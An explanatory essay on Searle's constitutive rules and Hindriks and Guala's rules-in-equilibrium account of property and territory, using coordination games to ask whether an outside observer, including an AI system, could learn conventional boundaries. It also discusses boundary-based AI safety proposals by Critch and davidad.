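# Institutional facts as equilibria, and whether conventional boundaries can be learned

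## Institutional facts, conventions and what it would mean to learn them

An institutional fact holds only because some human institution exists. For example, a parcel of grazing land may belong to Ann and not to her neighbour Ben. A surveyor measuring its slope or a chemist analysing its soil would find nothing in the ground that makes it Ann's. But her ownership isn't a matter of opinion. If Ben sincerely believes that the parcel is his, he is mistaken, and a court can tell him so. The opposite is a brute fact, such as that the parcel lies on clay, which would hold even if there had never been any people.

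The philosopher John Searle holds that the parcel is Ann's because people collectively accept rules under which she counts as its owner. In *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala (2015) argue that people follow property rules because each of them does best by following the rules as long as the others do. They call this the rules-in-equilibrium account. The disagreement bears on whether an outsider, human or machine, could work out who owns what by watching people. A patient observer might hope to learn this from behavior if incentives and expectations sustain ownership, but observing behavior may not be enough if ownership exists only because people represent it as existing.

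### Status functions and the powers that come with them

In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall keeps people out because it is high and solid, but over the years it decays into a line of stones that anyone could step across. If people still treat the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross, it does the wall's old job, but only because they collectively accept that it has a certain status. Searle calls a function that a thing or person can perform only through such acceptance a status function. Banknotes and presidents have status functions, but a knife doesn't need one to cut.

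When this kind of acceptance becomes regular, Searle writes it as a constitutive rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In Ann's case, a document that the seller signed and the registry recorded (X) counts as a transfer of ownership (Y) under the land law of her country (C). A regulative rule has the form "do X" or "if Y, do X", and it directs behaviour that could exist without it. Tieffenbach illustrates the contrast with table manners, which people can eat without, and the rules of chess, which make playing chess possible. Constitutive rules can also build on one another. Making certain noises counts as uttering a sentence, uttering that sentence counts as a promise, and the promise counts as entering a contract. Ann's purchase builds on many such layers, and it also depends on other institutions, including the bank that lent her the money.

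For Searle, the point of institutional facts is to create deontic powers, which are the rights, duties, permissions and authorizations that come with a status. Because the parcel is Ann's, she has authority over it and owes tax on it, and Ben has a duty to keep his sheep out. Searle holds that recognizing this duty gives Ben a reason for action that does not depend on what he wants. Ben has that reason even if his sheep are hungry and the grass is better on Ann's side. In a later lecture, *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle makes the stronger claim that people create every institutional fact by representing it as existing, and maintain it by continuing to do so. One of his examples is his own ownership of property in Berkeley.

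A conventional boundary is a limit that an institution sets on what others may do. Title, membership and jurisdiction each set limits of this kind.

- **Title** is the status of owning a thing. The car in the drive is mine, so you need my permission to take it.
- **Membership** is the status of belonging to a body that gives its members rights and duties. A citizen may vote in a national election and a tourist may not. States can be members as well, as France is of the European Union.
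- **Jurisdiction** is the authority of a court, agency or government over a place, a group of people or a kind of matter. A Californian licence authorizes its holder to drive in California because the state has authority over its roads.

Jurisdiction can be nearly invisible on the ground. An essay in The Avery Review describes a monument on the US-Mexico border, at a point with no wall. Visitors on the American side can step over a barrier to reach it, but US Border Patrol agents warn that Mexican police may arrest them if they do. Apart from the monument and the agents, nothing there marks an international boundary.

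### Coordination games and equilibria

The rival account starts from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together, and either of two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, would suit them both. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 if they don't. This is a coordination game, in which the players' interests largely coincide and they can succeed in more than one way.

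An equilibrium (strictly, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Both diners going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Fabio's. Nothing in the payoffs favours either, so each diner has to choose based on where they expect the other to go.

Now suppose one diner prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Dinner together is worth 2 to the diner whose favourite it is and 1 to the other, and missing each other is worth 0 to both. If they choose at random, independently of each other, there is an equilibrium in which each goes to his or her own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 each would get from dinner together at the other's favourite. If instead both see the same fair coin toss, and go to Luigi's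 on heads and Fabio's on tails, they always meet and each expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin while the other follows it. This is a correlated equilibrium, a set of strategies, each conditioned on a signal, from which no player gains by departing alone.

A traffic light works in the same way as the coin, and a feature of the landscape can too. In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks (2014) explain how a border could arise between two herding peoples who use a dry riverbed as the signal. They also note that every strategy in a correlated equilibrium has the form "if X then do Y". The players have a rule to follow, which an outside observer sees as a regularity in their behaviour.

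### Lewis's definition of convention

The philosopher David Lewis used these ideas in his book *Convention* (1969) to define what a convention is. His definition concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population P in a situation S that keeps recurring. Let P be the drivers of the United States, S the meeting of two cars on a two-way road, and R the practice of keeping right. R is a convention if and only if the following hold:

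1. Everyone conforms to R. American drivers do keep right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. A driver coming round a bend counts on the oncoming car to be in the other lane.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Drivers want to avoid collisions and care little which side they use.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. If all the others keep right, I want to keep right, and I want the last stray driver to keep right as well.
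5. There is an alternative regularity R′ that excludes R and that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one did. Keeping left is such an alternative.

These conditions must also be common knowledge in P, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

An equilibrium requires only that I have no reason to deviate, but clause 4 also requires that I want you not to deviate. The economist Robert Sugden argues that conventions of property fail this clause, because someone who stands firm over a possession wants rivals to yield, not to stand firm too. Clause 5 makes a convention arbitrary. Driving on the right is no better than driving on the left, so a person who knew everything about cars, roads and human reflexes but nothing about American history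 could not deduce that Americans drive on the right.

Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of Lewis's definition. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe, for religious reasons, that their language is the only possible one. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, so Lewis assumes that the parties to a convention understand more about it than they need to. If Burge is right, a learner could take part in a convention without recognizing it as one.

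Margaret Gilbert's objection bears more directly on property. She holds that a convention concerns what people ought to do, while Lewis's conditions cover only what they do, expect and prefer. Lewis had anticipated this complaint. He argued that someone who breaks a convention acts against his own preferences and everybody else's, so others will tend to reproach or distrust him, and the convention tends to become a norm. Gilbert replied that a tendency isn't enough, since rational agents could in principle satisfy all of Lewis's conditions without regarding the regularity as a norm. She seems right about the logic. Whether the gap matters in practice depends on how often real conventions lack the norm. Conventions of ownership presumably seldom do, since trespass commonly brings anger and lawsuits.

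### Salience, and how a convention gets started

A definition of convention leaves open how people settle on one equilibrium when several would do. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling answered that they choose the salient option, or focal point, which stands out among equally good options and so lets people coordinate without communicating. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not been able to agree on a place. Many chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, and according to the American Economic Association, many students also chose noon as the time.

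Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling explained the answers to Steelman in *Thomas Schelling*, an interview from 2005. His respondents in the 1950s were largely Yale students. Most men and women in New England then attended separate colleges, couples met in New York, and their trains all came into Grand Central. When he asked later students the same question, they almost never gave that answer. He first had the idea on a drive across the country with two friends, after they lost one another in San Antonio. Each privately worked out where to go if it happened again, and all three picked the main post office. Several buildings, including the town hall and the police station, met their practical criteria, but before leaving home each had given his mother a list of cities where he would collect his mail. A stranger who had the same map and reasoned equally well might well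 have gone to the town hall.

Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* describes how salience can grow into convention without anyone making an agreement. The first time people face a coordination problem, they do whatever occurs to them, and because their minds work alike, they succeed more often than chance would predict. Each success sets a precedent that makes the same choice more likely next time, until people have the mutual expectations that Lewis's definition requires. Lepore and Stone contrast this with the waggle dance that honeybees use to signal where nectar is. The dance solves a coordination problem, but if it is hardwired, the bees could not have conformed to any other pattern, so it isn't a convention. On this reading, the parties to a convention must have learned or negotiated it.

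David Hume proposed in the eighteenth century that property arises in this way. In his account, it comes from a convention of letting each person peacefully enjoy what they have acquired, and nobody needed to promise to keep that convention.

### The rule, the fact and the disposition

Suppose a newcomer arrives in Ann's valley and has to find out where to walk, graze and build. The newcomer might acquire the general rule, the particular fact, or the disposition to respect it. Having one does not guarantee having the others.

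The general rule determines how people in that community gain and lose title. It might require a deed and an entry in a register, or give land to whoever clears it. Every sale, inheritance and quarrel the newcomer witnesses adds to their evidence about the rule.

The particular fact is who holds title to this parcel. The newcomer could observe a thousand sales elsewhere in the valley without learning whether Ann sold her parcel to Ben last Tuesday. To learn that, the newcomer must have seen the sale or find some trace of it, such as a deed, a register entry, or the behaviour of people who know. Searle notes that a particular case of ownership normally presupposes a general institution of property. But a person who understands almost nothing of land law can still learn who owns a parcel by looking up the name in a register.

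The disposition is the readiness to act on the rule and the fact, by keeping off Ann's land or asking her first. A competent burglar knows the rules of property and whose house it is, but lacks the disposition. A sheepdog that never crosses the line of stones behaves as the rule requires but has no notion of title. The same distinction applies at a traffic light. The rule is that drivers stop at red, the fact is that this light is red now, and the disposition is the readiness to brake, which one driver has and another lacks.

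Searle doubts that observing physical events could ever reveal institutional facts. In his example, a dog can see a man carry a ball across a line, and a trainer could teach it to bark when that happens, but the dog cannot see a touchdown, because nothing in the physical facts supplies the content "touchdown". A system that learns from human language is in a different position, since Searle locates the missing content in language. His example is therefore a much stronger objection to learning from movements alone than to learning from what people say and write.

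The particular fact can also differ depending on whom one asks. Searle takes a case from the economist Hernando de Soto, who found that many people in countries such as Egypt hold land without a deed. Their neighbours recognize them as owners, and Searle accepts that this recognition gives them real rights and duties. But these do not extend to dealings where the wider society demands official proof, so the owners cannot borrow against the land and the state cannot tax them on it. A newcomer who watched the neighbours would therefore identify an owner whom a bank would not recognize without a deed.

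### Boundaries in proposals for AI safety

The question of whether an AI system could learn such limits comes largely from work on what the researcher Andrew Critch calls «boundaries», meaning the approximate causal separation of regions in a physical or abstract space. His examples, which the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces, include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a computer firewall, a fence around a family's yard and a national border. He says he does not mean just any arbitrary constraint or social norm.

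Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences and easier to direct a machine toward. Preferences are subjective, and others can observe them only indirectly, through behaviour. He argues that a boundary is often visible to different observers, who can find it by measuring mutual information, or how much the state of one region reveals about the state of another. In his example, an electrician may enter your home and repair the thermostat because you agreed to it, but may not use the thermostat to send messages from your email account.

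David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, built a safety plan partly on this idea. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), he conjectured that people could write down an understandable set of features of possible futures such that keeping those features near zero would make existential catastrophe unlikely. He was optimistic largely because Critch and Scott Garrabrant had made progress towards formalizing boundaries as a natural abstraction, roughly a concept that very different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. (A natural latent is a mathematical version of this idea.) In February 2024, in Lakin and davidad's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agreed that locating and protecting the important boundaries in the world would secure much, though not all, of what "safety" should mean. These were mainly the boundaries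 around human beings. Chris Lakin, who put the claims to him, added that nations and institutions might have them too, and davidad accepted this "to first order". By March 2024 he regarded the 2022 draft as largely superseded by his later programme, Safeguarded AI.

The idea is harder to apply to institutions. Critch's own list includes the yard fence and the national border, and he counts moving one company's money to another without permission as a violation. A fence physically separates two regions, but Searle's line of stones separates them only as long as people respect it, and two companies' balances at the same bank may be only two entries in one database. Respect for a line leaves a statistical trace, since footprints and sheep droppings stop there, and an observer who measured mutual information might find it. But the trace depends on conduct, so if Ben grazes his flock on Ann's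 side for ten years, it moves with the flock, whether or not title to the land has moved.

A reader called miyazono made a related point in a comment on Lakin and davidad's dialogue. One would expect a single intuitive answer for some boundaries, such as the outline of a human body, but for others people have to choose among several candidates. Miyazono's examples of the second kind were property rights and the sovereignty of municipalities, which one could perhaps formalize as boundaries, but which vary widely from place to place because culture, local law and custom shape them first. Miyazono saw this partly as an advantage, because developers could build systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects instead of deriving them from scratch. Miyazono also conceded that boundaries which emerge without any such choice may be enough if the aim is only to preserve life.

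## How ownership and territory arise as rules in equilibrium

When several boundaries would work about equally well, people have to settle on one, and they sometimes do so without a meeting or a lawgiver. Hindriks and Guala model this with a small game about land. They use the game to argue that Searle's constitutive rules are ordinary regulative rules to which people have added a name.

### The property game

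Suppose that Ann and Ben come upon a piece of grazing land before anyone in the valley has any notion of ownership. Each can use the land or stay off it. If both use it, they fight, which is the worst result for both. If one uses it and the other stays off, the user does best. If both stay off, they avoid a fight but waste the grass. The payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first:

| | Ben uses | Ben stays off |
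|---|---|---|
| **Ann uses** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Ann stays off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Biologists call this game hawk-dove and economists call it chicken. It has two equilibria in which each player picks a single action. In one, Ann uses the land and Ben stays off. Ben would get 0 instead of 1 by joining her, and Ann would get 1 instead of 2 by leaving. In the other, the roles are reversed. The outcomes that treat the two alike are unstable, because either player would do better to leave if both use the land, and to move in if both stay off. So a stable outcome has to favour one of them, and the payoffs don't determine which.

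Ann and Ben could each privately toss a coin and use the land on heads. The four combinations are then equally likely, so Ann expects ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 1, and so does Ben. This is also an equilibrium, because against someone who uses the land half the time, using it yields ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 and staying off also yields 1. But it's a poor one, because they fight one time in four and each could get 1 for certain by always staying off.

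Now suppose both of them base their choice on who got there first, so that the first to arrive uses the land and the other stays off. They never fight, and each gets 2 when first and 1 when second. If each is first equally often, each averages ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

Neither Ann nor Ben gains by departing from the rule. When Ann arrives first, she expects Ben to stay off, so she gets 2 by using the land and only 1 by leaving it. When she arrives second, she expects Ben to use it, so she gets 1 by staying off and 0 by fighting. Following the rule is her best choice in both cases, and the same goes for Ben. Their strategies are therefore a correlated equilibrium, with the order of arrival in place of the diners' coin. Guala and Hindriks work out the averages for a version of the game about grazing. Against someone who follows the rule, a player who always grazes and a player who never grazes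 each average 1, less than the 1.5 they would get by following it too. The player who always grazes also lowers the rule-follower's average to 0.5.

A rule of ownership can be stable even if it splits the gains unevenly and unfairly. If Ann lives nearer and arrives first nine times in ten, she averages 1.9 and Ben 1.1. Ben may well resent this, but he can't do better by departing from the rule while Ann follows it, because whenever he arrives second, he would get 0 from a fight instead of 1.

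The result depends on the payoffs. If Ben were strong or desperate enough to prefer a fight over the grass to walking away, he would use the land whatever Ann did, and arriving first would not help her. Hindriks and Guala also assume that each player meets a different opponent every time. If the same two people kept meeting indefinitely and could build reputations, the game would have more equilibria.

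### Which equilibria are institutions

Hindriks and Guala count an equilibrium as an institution only if it arises in a coordination problem with several equilibria, the players correlate their strategies using a signal, and the players can represent the equilibrium in symbols.

Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium but not an institution, because the players have nothing to coordinate. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Neither player needs to know what the other will do, and no signal would change their choices. Overfishing often has this structure. Every boat in a harbour may take too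 many fish, year after year, and this is a stable regularity without being an institution. Hindriks (2021), in *Institutions and their strength*, calls such a regularity a competitive practice.

Another standard game, the stag hunt, illustrates the requirement of correlation. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hare hunter is sure of a meal and needn't consider what the other does, while a stag hunter goes hungry unless the other hunts stag too. Hindriks and Guala therefore count only the stag-hunting equilibrium as an institution.

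Hindriks and Guala add symbolic representation to their account of institutions in order to exclude animal conventions. Male speckled wood butterflies patrol patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they mate. When a second male flies into an occupied patch, the two skirmish briefly, and the newcomer nearly always leaves. This is the rule of first occupation, and biologists model it with the same hawk-dove game. The butterflies inherit this rule and can't switch to another, whereas people can coordinate on age, a coin toss, a fence or a date in a register, and can replace one signal with another. Hindriks and Guala attribute this flexibility to people's ability to represent a strategy and act on that representation. They distinguish a rule that an observer formulates to summarize what others do from a rule that an agent uses to guide her own conduct. "The first one there keeps the patch"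 is only an observer's rule when a biologist writes it about butterflies, but Ann and Ben could use the same sentence to decide what to do.

How much representation this takes is less clear. In their companion paper, Guala and Hindriks allow that a convention of property could persist through imitation alone, without anyone formulating the rule, which seems to conflict with the third requirement. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that people need to represent when to act, but not the institution itself. Risjord reads Guala this way in a review that shares the title of Guala's 2016 book, *Understanding Institutions*. On that reading, herders can maintain a border if they believe something like "we are south of the river, so we may graze here", even if they have no concept of a border.

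### Earlier combinations of rules and equilibria

Hindriks and Guala credit economists with combining rules and equilibria before they did. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, compare two schools. One treats institutions as the rules of a society's game and studies how people choose those rules, but takes enforcement as given. The other treats institutions as equilibria and studies why people comply. Greif and Kingston think the two are complementary, but that the second handles enforcement better. The rule that Americans drive on the right works because it leads every driver to expect the others to do so. If a legislature required women to drive on the right and men on the left, drivers would not follow the rule, because even those who expected others to follow it would have no reason to do so themselves.

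According to Takizawa (2017), in *Masahiko Aoki's Conception of Institutions*, Aoki's 2001 book defined an institution as a self-sustaining system of shared beliefs about how people repeatedly play a game. Nobody in a large society can know in detail what everyone else will do, so people keep in mind only the salient features of the equilibrium. Aoki (2007), in *Endogenizing institutions and institutional changes*, based his definition on common knowledge of those self-sustaining features. By 2011 he was putting more emphasis on things outside people's heads, such as public symbols, that let each person work out what the others believe.

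Takizawa considers Hindriks and Guala's account essentially Aokian in spirit. Aoki also tried to include constitutive rules, in *Strategies and Public Propositions in Games of Institutional Change, Comparative Historical Cases*. Hindriks and Guala's main addition is to derive constitutive rules explicitly from regulative ones. In *Précis of Understanding Institutions*, Guala traces that argument to work Hindriks published in 2005 and 2009.

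### From two strategies to the word "property"

The derivation starts from what Ann and Ben do in the game and ends with a rule of Searle's kind. Real ownership covers much more than use, so Hindriks and Guala put a star after the word "property" to mark the simple version. Call it proto-property. With Ann and Ben as the players, the steps are:

- **s1:** Ann uses the land if she occupied it first, and stays off if Ben did.
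- **s2:** Ben uses the land if he occupied it first, and stays off if Ann did.
- **R (summary rule):** Whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use.
- **B (base rule):** If a person is the first to occupy a piece of land, it is her proto-property.
- **S (status rule):** If a piece of land is a person's proto-property, she has the right to its exclusive use.
- **C (constitutive rule):** B and S together.

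The strategies s1 and s2 are regulative rules in Searle's sense. R combines them into one sentence that applies to anybody. It turns the instruction to use the land into a right of use, and it covers the instruction to stay off with the word "exclusive".

R links a condition (being first) to a consequence (the right) without needing a name for anything. The next step is to put a new word, "property", between the two. B states when the word applies, and S states what follows when it does. Together they make C, which has Searle's form: land that someone was the first to occupy counts as her property in this valley. Hindriks and Guala think Searle's formula is incomplete without S, since "counts as property" means little until someone specifies what an owner may do.

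The word "exclusive" must be kept when R is split into B and S. Hindriks and Guala leave it out of their formal statement of S, although they include it in the explanation just before. Without it, B and S would entitle Ann to graze the land but would not bar Ben from grazing there, so combining them would no longer give back R.

The same distinction between base rules and status rules applies to money. In medieval Finland, the base rule was that squirrel pelts were money, and the status rule was that money is a medium of exchange. Elsewhere, shells or coins were money, but the status rule was the same. Hindriks and Guala connect this variety with game theory: where a coordination problem has several equilibria, different societies can settle on different ones, and each will have its own base rule.

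They also have to say what "counts as" means, and on their reading pelts count as money if people collectively accept them as money. This acceptance may consist only of the preferences, expectations and common knowledge that game theorists already use, or it may require something more. They stay neutral on this because the derivation works either way. Searle, however, denies that regulative rules are enough to make an institution.

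### Belnap's two tests

A new word can bring new commitments. Suppose a village adopts the word "witch" with the rules that a woman who keeps a black cat is a witch and that witches cause droughts. The villagers can now infer that women who keep black cats cause droughts. This conclusion doesn't contain the word "witch", and they had no grounds for it before.

The logician Nuel Belnap proposed two tests that a rigorous definition must pass. Conservativeness requires that adding the new term create no contradiction and no new conclusion that can be stated without the term. The witch rules fail this test. Eliminability requires that people can replace the term with words they already understood. "Bachelor", defined as an unmarried man, passes both tests.

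B and S have the same form as the witch rules, but they pass the test of conservativeness. Their only consequence that doesn't mention proto-property is R, the rule that a first occupier has the right to exclusive use, and R was already in force. If the people of the valley had not already followed R, adopting B and S would have committed them to something new. Hindriks and Guala accept that adopting a constitutive rule can create an institution in this way, but they point out that adopting R would have created the same one.

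To show that "proto-property" is eliminable, Hindriks and Guala reverse the split. They remove the word and join the condition in B to the consequence in S, which recovers R. Strictly, this recovers the rule but doesn't translate every sentence that contains the word. B gives one way for land to become proto-property and leaves open whether there are others, so nobody could restate "this field is not Ann's proto-property" in the older vocabulary. Reading B as "if and only if" fixes this, and Hindriks and Guala seem to intend that reading, since they describe first occupation as what it takes for land to become someone's. Modern property would need a much longer B, with purchase, inheritance and gift among the conditions. Purchases and deeds are themselves institutional facts, so a full elimination would have to remove those words too. This may be possible, but Hindriks and Guala don't do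 it for any real body of law.

Guala and Hindriks conclude that behaviour in accordance with R is "extensionally equivalent" to behaviour in accordance with B and S. Two descriptions are extensionally equivalent when they pick out exactly the same things, even if they differ in meaning. The usual example in philosophy is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". Here, an act complies with R exactly when it complies with both B and S. People who have the word may still think or argue differently from people who lack it. Guala and Hindriks hold that the word is useful because it saves effort. An owner can dig, plough, harvest and sell as well as graze, and one word replaces that list. They suspect that driving on the left has no name because a single short rule covers nearly all of it.

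### Where the right comes from

Belnap's tests apply only to the step from R to C. The earlier step, from the strategies to R, is a larger change. The strategies are about using land and staying off it, but R is about a right, and Ann can have a right to a field she leaves empty all year.

Guala and Hindriks handle this by modelling an obligation as a loss in payoff for breaking the rule. The loss might come from a fine, the neighbours' anger or a bad conscience, and they deliberately leave open which. This loss can change what kind of game people are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that defecting against a cooperator now lowers the defector's payoff by 3, from 3 to 0. A player who expects cooperation then does better to cooperate and get 2. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, so the players have the kind of coordination problem that a rule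 can help solve.

Risjord objects that this reduces the content of "ought" to a calculation of what a transgressor would lose, and that Guala takes this position in his book without a sustained argument. The objection has force against the property game in particular, because the strategies s1 and s2 would be stable between two people who had never thought about rights and only wanted to avoid a fight. The game alone therefore can't explain why the word "right" belongs in R. The step from R to C is much more secure than the step from the strategies to R.

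### Territory and the dry river

Guala and Hindriks apply the same analysis to territory in a fable about two herding peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka. The Nuer enter the valley of the river Sobat from the north and the Dinka from the south, both looking for pasture. Each people grazes as far as the river, which cattle can't easily cross. Over the years the climate changes and the river dries up, leaving only a strip of sand between the two herds. Both peoples can now reach any patch of grass in the valley, and for each patch they face the property game with the same payoffs as before.

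The Nuer and the Dinka avoid war by keeping to their old sides of the riverbed. The Nuer graze only the patches north of it, and the Dinka graze only those south of it. If a patch is equally likely to lie on either side, each people's average payoff is 1.5. The dry riverbed couldn't stop a raid, but both peoples treat it as a border. Searle's example of a wall that crumbled into a line of stones is similar, and Guala and Hindriks offer their fable to explain how a physical barrier could become a conventional border.

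Here the base rule is that land north of the riverbed is Nuer property, and the status rule is that only the Nuer graze Nuer property. The status rule describes grazing without mentioning a right. Guala and Hindriks introduce what each people may do later. On their account, the property existed before anyone stated either rule, and the name only gave people a shorter way to refer to what they were already doing.

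Mathematically, the herders could just as well have grazed according to the weather or the day of the week instead of the river, and Guala and Hindriks remark that one could construct thousands of such equilibria. The riverbed is salient because both peoples had stopped there for years. Guala and Hindriks concede that game theory doesn't explain which signals people naturally find salient, and that the explanation has to come from history, psychology and biology.

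In a second version of the fable, there is no river. The elders of both peoples meet on the plain, negotiate, and announce that the Nuer will graze north of the meeting place and the Dinka south of it. If the herders respect the elders, or if the announcement stands out, everyone expects everyone else to follow it and so has a reason to follow it too. Guala and Hindriks argue that the declaration picks out one equilibrium among many, as a public coin toss would, rather than creating the border by itself.

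The fable is a thin model of territory. To follow its rule, a herder must know who counts as a Nuer as well as which way is north, and the model doesn't explain how membership is decided. It also covers only grazing. Jurisdiction would need further status rules about who may tax, arrest and judge the people north of the sand. Guala and Hindriks say they can extend their method to such cases by adding consequences to the status rule, as they do with the right to transfer land. This is logically possible, but Risjord fairly complains that Guala's book relies heavily on toy examples.

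### What a newcomer could learn by watching

If the derivation holds, a newcomer who had never heard the word "property" could in principle still discover the institution. The word doesn't change who grazes or who stays off under R, so someone who watched only the herds couldn't tell a valley that had the word from one that lacked it. The newcomer would have to find which feature of the situation predicts who uses the land and who gives way. Seeing Ann use the land on days she arrived first, and Ben on days he did, would support the rule of first occupation, as long as no rival explanation, such as that the older person always gets the grass, fit equally well.

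Greif and Kingston argue that a rule can coordinate people only if it depends on something they can observe. For example, drivers who can't tell how old a pedestrian is can't give way according to age. The signal that sustains a rule of ownership must therefore be available to the people who follow it, and an outsider with the same access might be able to find it. Watching people may sometimes even work better than asking them. Guala argues that people can be wrong about their own institutions, because what an institution is depends on its function, not on what they think about it.

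Other parts of an equilibrium are harder to see. Greif and Kingston point out that it rests partly on expectations about things that never happen. If Ben always stays off because he expects Ann's brothers to beat him, the newcomer will never see a beating and may not guess that the brothers matter.

The newcomer will also go wrong where people widely break a rule they still acknowledge. Hindriks gives the example of a place where littering is forbidden but rampant. Someone who learned only from people's behavior would conclude that littering is the local custom. Partly for this reason, he has since extended the rules-in-equilibrium account into a theory on which what people regularly do can differ from the rule that governs it. An institution is easiest to learn by observation when people follow its rules.

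Even then, some signals are easier to use than others. In the Sobat valley, a newcomer who had worked out the rule could apply it to any patch of grass by looking for the strip of sand. In Ann's valley, the signal is an event that is over as soon as the second person arrives. A newcomer who missed it would have to work out whose field it was by noticing that Ben keeps his sheep off it.

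## Searle's objections and the replies

Searle commented on Hindriks and Guala's paper in 2015. He argued that only constitutive rules can begin to explain institutions, because we can't even raise the question of where rights and obligations come from within a theory built on regulative rules or equilibria. If he is right, a newcomer who worked out who grazes where in Ann's valley, and why nobody gains by doing otherwise, would still not know what it is for a parcel to be Ann's. Hindriks and Guala replied to Searle and five other commentators the same year, and some of their answers to him are in their earlier papers.

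### Commands and rights

In the property game, Ann's strategy is to use the land if she occupied it first and to stay off if Ben did. Searle reads this as a command and objects that owners don't have to do anything with their property. Ann may graze her parcel or leave it empty. He also asks how the word "right" got into rule R, which gives the first occupier the right to exclusive use. Neither player's strategy includes a right, so he thinks Hindriks and Guala added it without justification.

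The complaint about commands is the weaker half of this objection. A strategy in game theory only specifies what a player does in each situation, and the imperative mood is a convenient way of writing it down, so Ann's strategy is not an order to graze. As Guala and Hindriks note, the rule is normative at this stage only in the sense that following it serves a player's interests, given what the others do.

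But planning to graze a field doesn't give someone a right to graze it, and the game's payoffs support Searle on this point. Suppose Ann got to the field first but leaves it empty this year, and Ben knows this. He gets 1 by staying off and 2 by moving in, so he moves in. The equilibrium protects Ann only while she is using the land. Ben will respect her empty field only if moving in carries a penalty greater than 1, such as a fine, an injury or guilt.

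Guala and Hindriks make this repair themselves when they turn the herders' grazing rule into a norm. They replace the instruction to graze with a permission for the Nuer and a prohibition for the Dinka, and treat a permission as the absence of a prohibition. The Nuer may then let the grass grow, plough the land or rent it to an oil company. On this account, an owner's right consists largely of the lower payoffs other people get if they interfere.

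In *The Normativity of Institutions*, Guala (2015) defends leaving open where these costs come from. Someone who tells a driver that she ought to slow down may mean that the police will fine her, that she will be a bad person if she causes an accident, or that God will punish her. Guala expects several such mechanisms to operate at once, much as a predator can find its prey by sight, hearing or smell. He thinks the costs can sometimes be measured. For littering in Singapore, the cost is the three-hundred-dollar fine multiplied by the chance of being fined. For a woman who clears the snow outside her house out of a sense of duty, measuring the cost would require knowing how strongly she would have preferred to watch television.

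Searle thinks this reverses the order of desire and reason in obligation. If I want a beer, my desire is my reason for drinking it, but if I have an obligation, I first recognize a reason to act, and recognizing it may then make me want to. He complains that economists treat keeping a promise as a pleasure like drinking beer.

A related theory avoids this charge by allowing more kinds of motive. In *The Incentivized Action View of Institutional Facts and the Searlean View*, Smit, Buekens and du Plessis hold that a thing has an institutional status when people have incentives to act towards it in certain ways. They count any reason for action as an incentive, including a moral belief. Searle's line of stones can therefore be a boundary even if nobody could ever enforce it, as long as people believe they should not cross it.

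This makes room for unselfish people, but Smit and colleagues don't explain the "should" in the belief that one should not cross the line. They have removed institutional words, such as "boundary" and "property", and kept the ordinary moral one. That is enough to show that institutional facts need no special vocabulary, which is their aim. Hindriks and Guala could do the same, but they would then have to admit that Searle is right that R adds something to the two strategies instead of summarizing them.

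Guala also argues that normativity is not essential to institutions, at least not the kind that philosophers such as Gilbert and Searle have in mind. His example is apartheid. Nelson Mandela recalled that the firm where he worked expected its black lawyers not to use the same teacups as the white employees. It would be bizarre to say that black South Africans had collectively agreed to such rules. They conformed because others expected them to and punished those who refused. Searle had already moved in this direction by 2010, when he required only that people recognize an institution, not approve of it, and accepted that individual attitudes and mutual belief can sometimes amount to recognition.

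The teacup example supports the claim that an institution doesn't need the consent of everyone it binds. People enforced an "ought" about the teacups against others who had no commitment to it. Because there was still an "ought", the example doesn't support the broader claim that institutions can do without norms. The narrower claim matters for membership and jurisdiction as much as for property.

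### A new level of fact

Searle's second objection is that regulative rules only govern behaviour that already exists, whereas constitutive rules add a second level of facts. For example, a constitutive rule can turn the brute fact that I occupied a field first into the institutional fact that the field is mine. Searle holds that applying such a rule always amounts to declaring that a new fact exists. He grants that Hindriks and Guala see both levels, but he thinks that no set of rules about occupying and using land could produce the institutional one.

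The reply to Searle's second objection is the derivation in which "property" abbreviates a condition and a consequence. Searle would point out that the consequence still mentions a right, which is his first objection again. The second objection therefore adds little to the first. If expectations and costs can account for Ann's right, there is no further level to explain, and if they can't, naming the right won't explain it.

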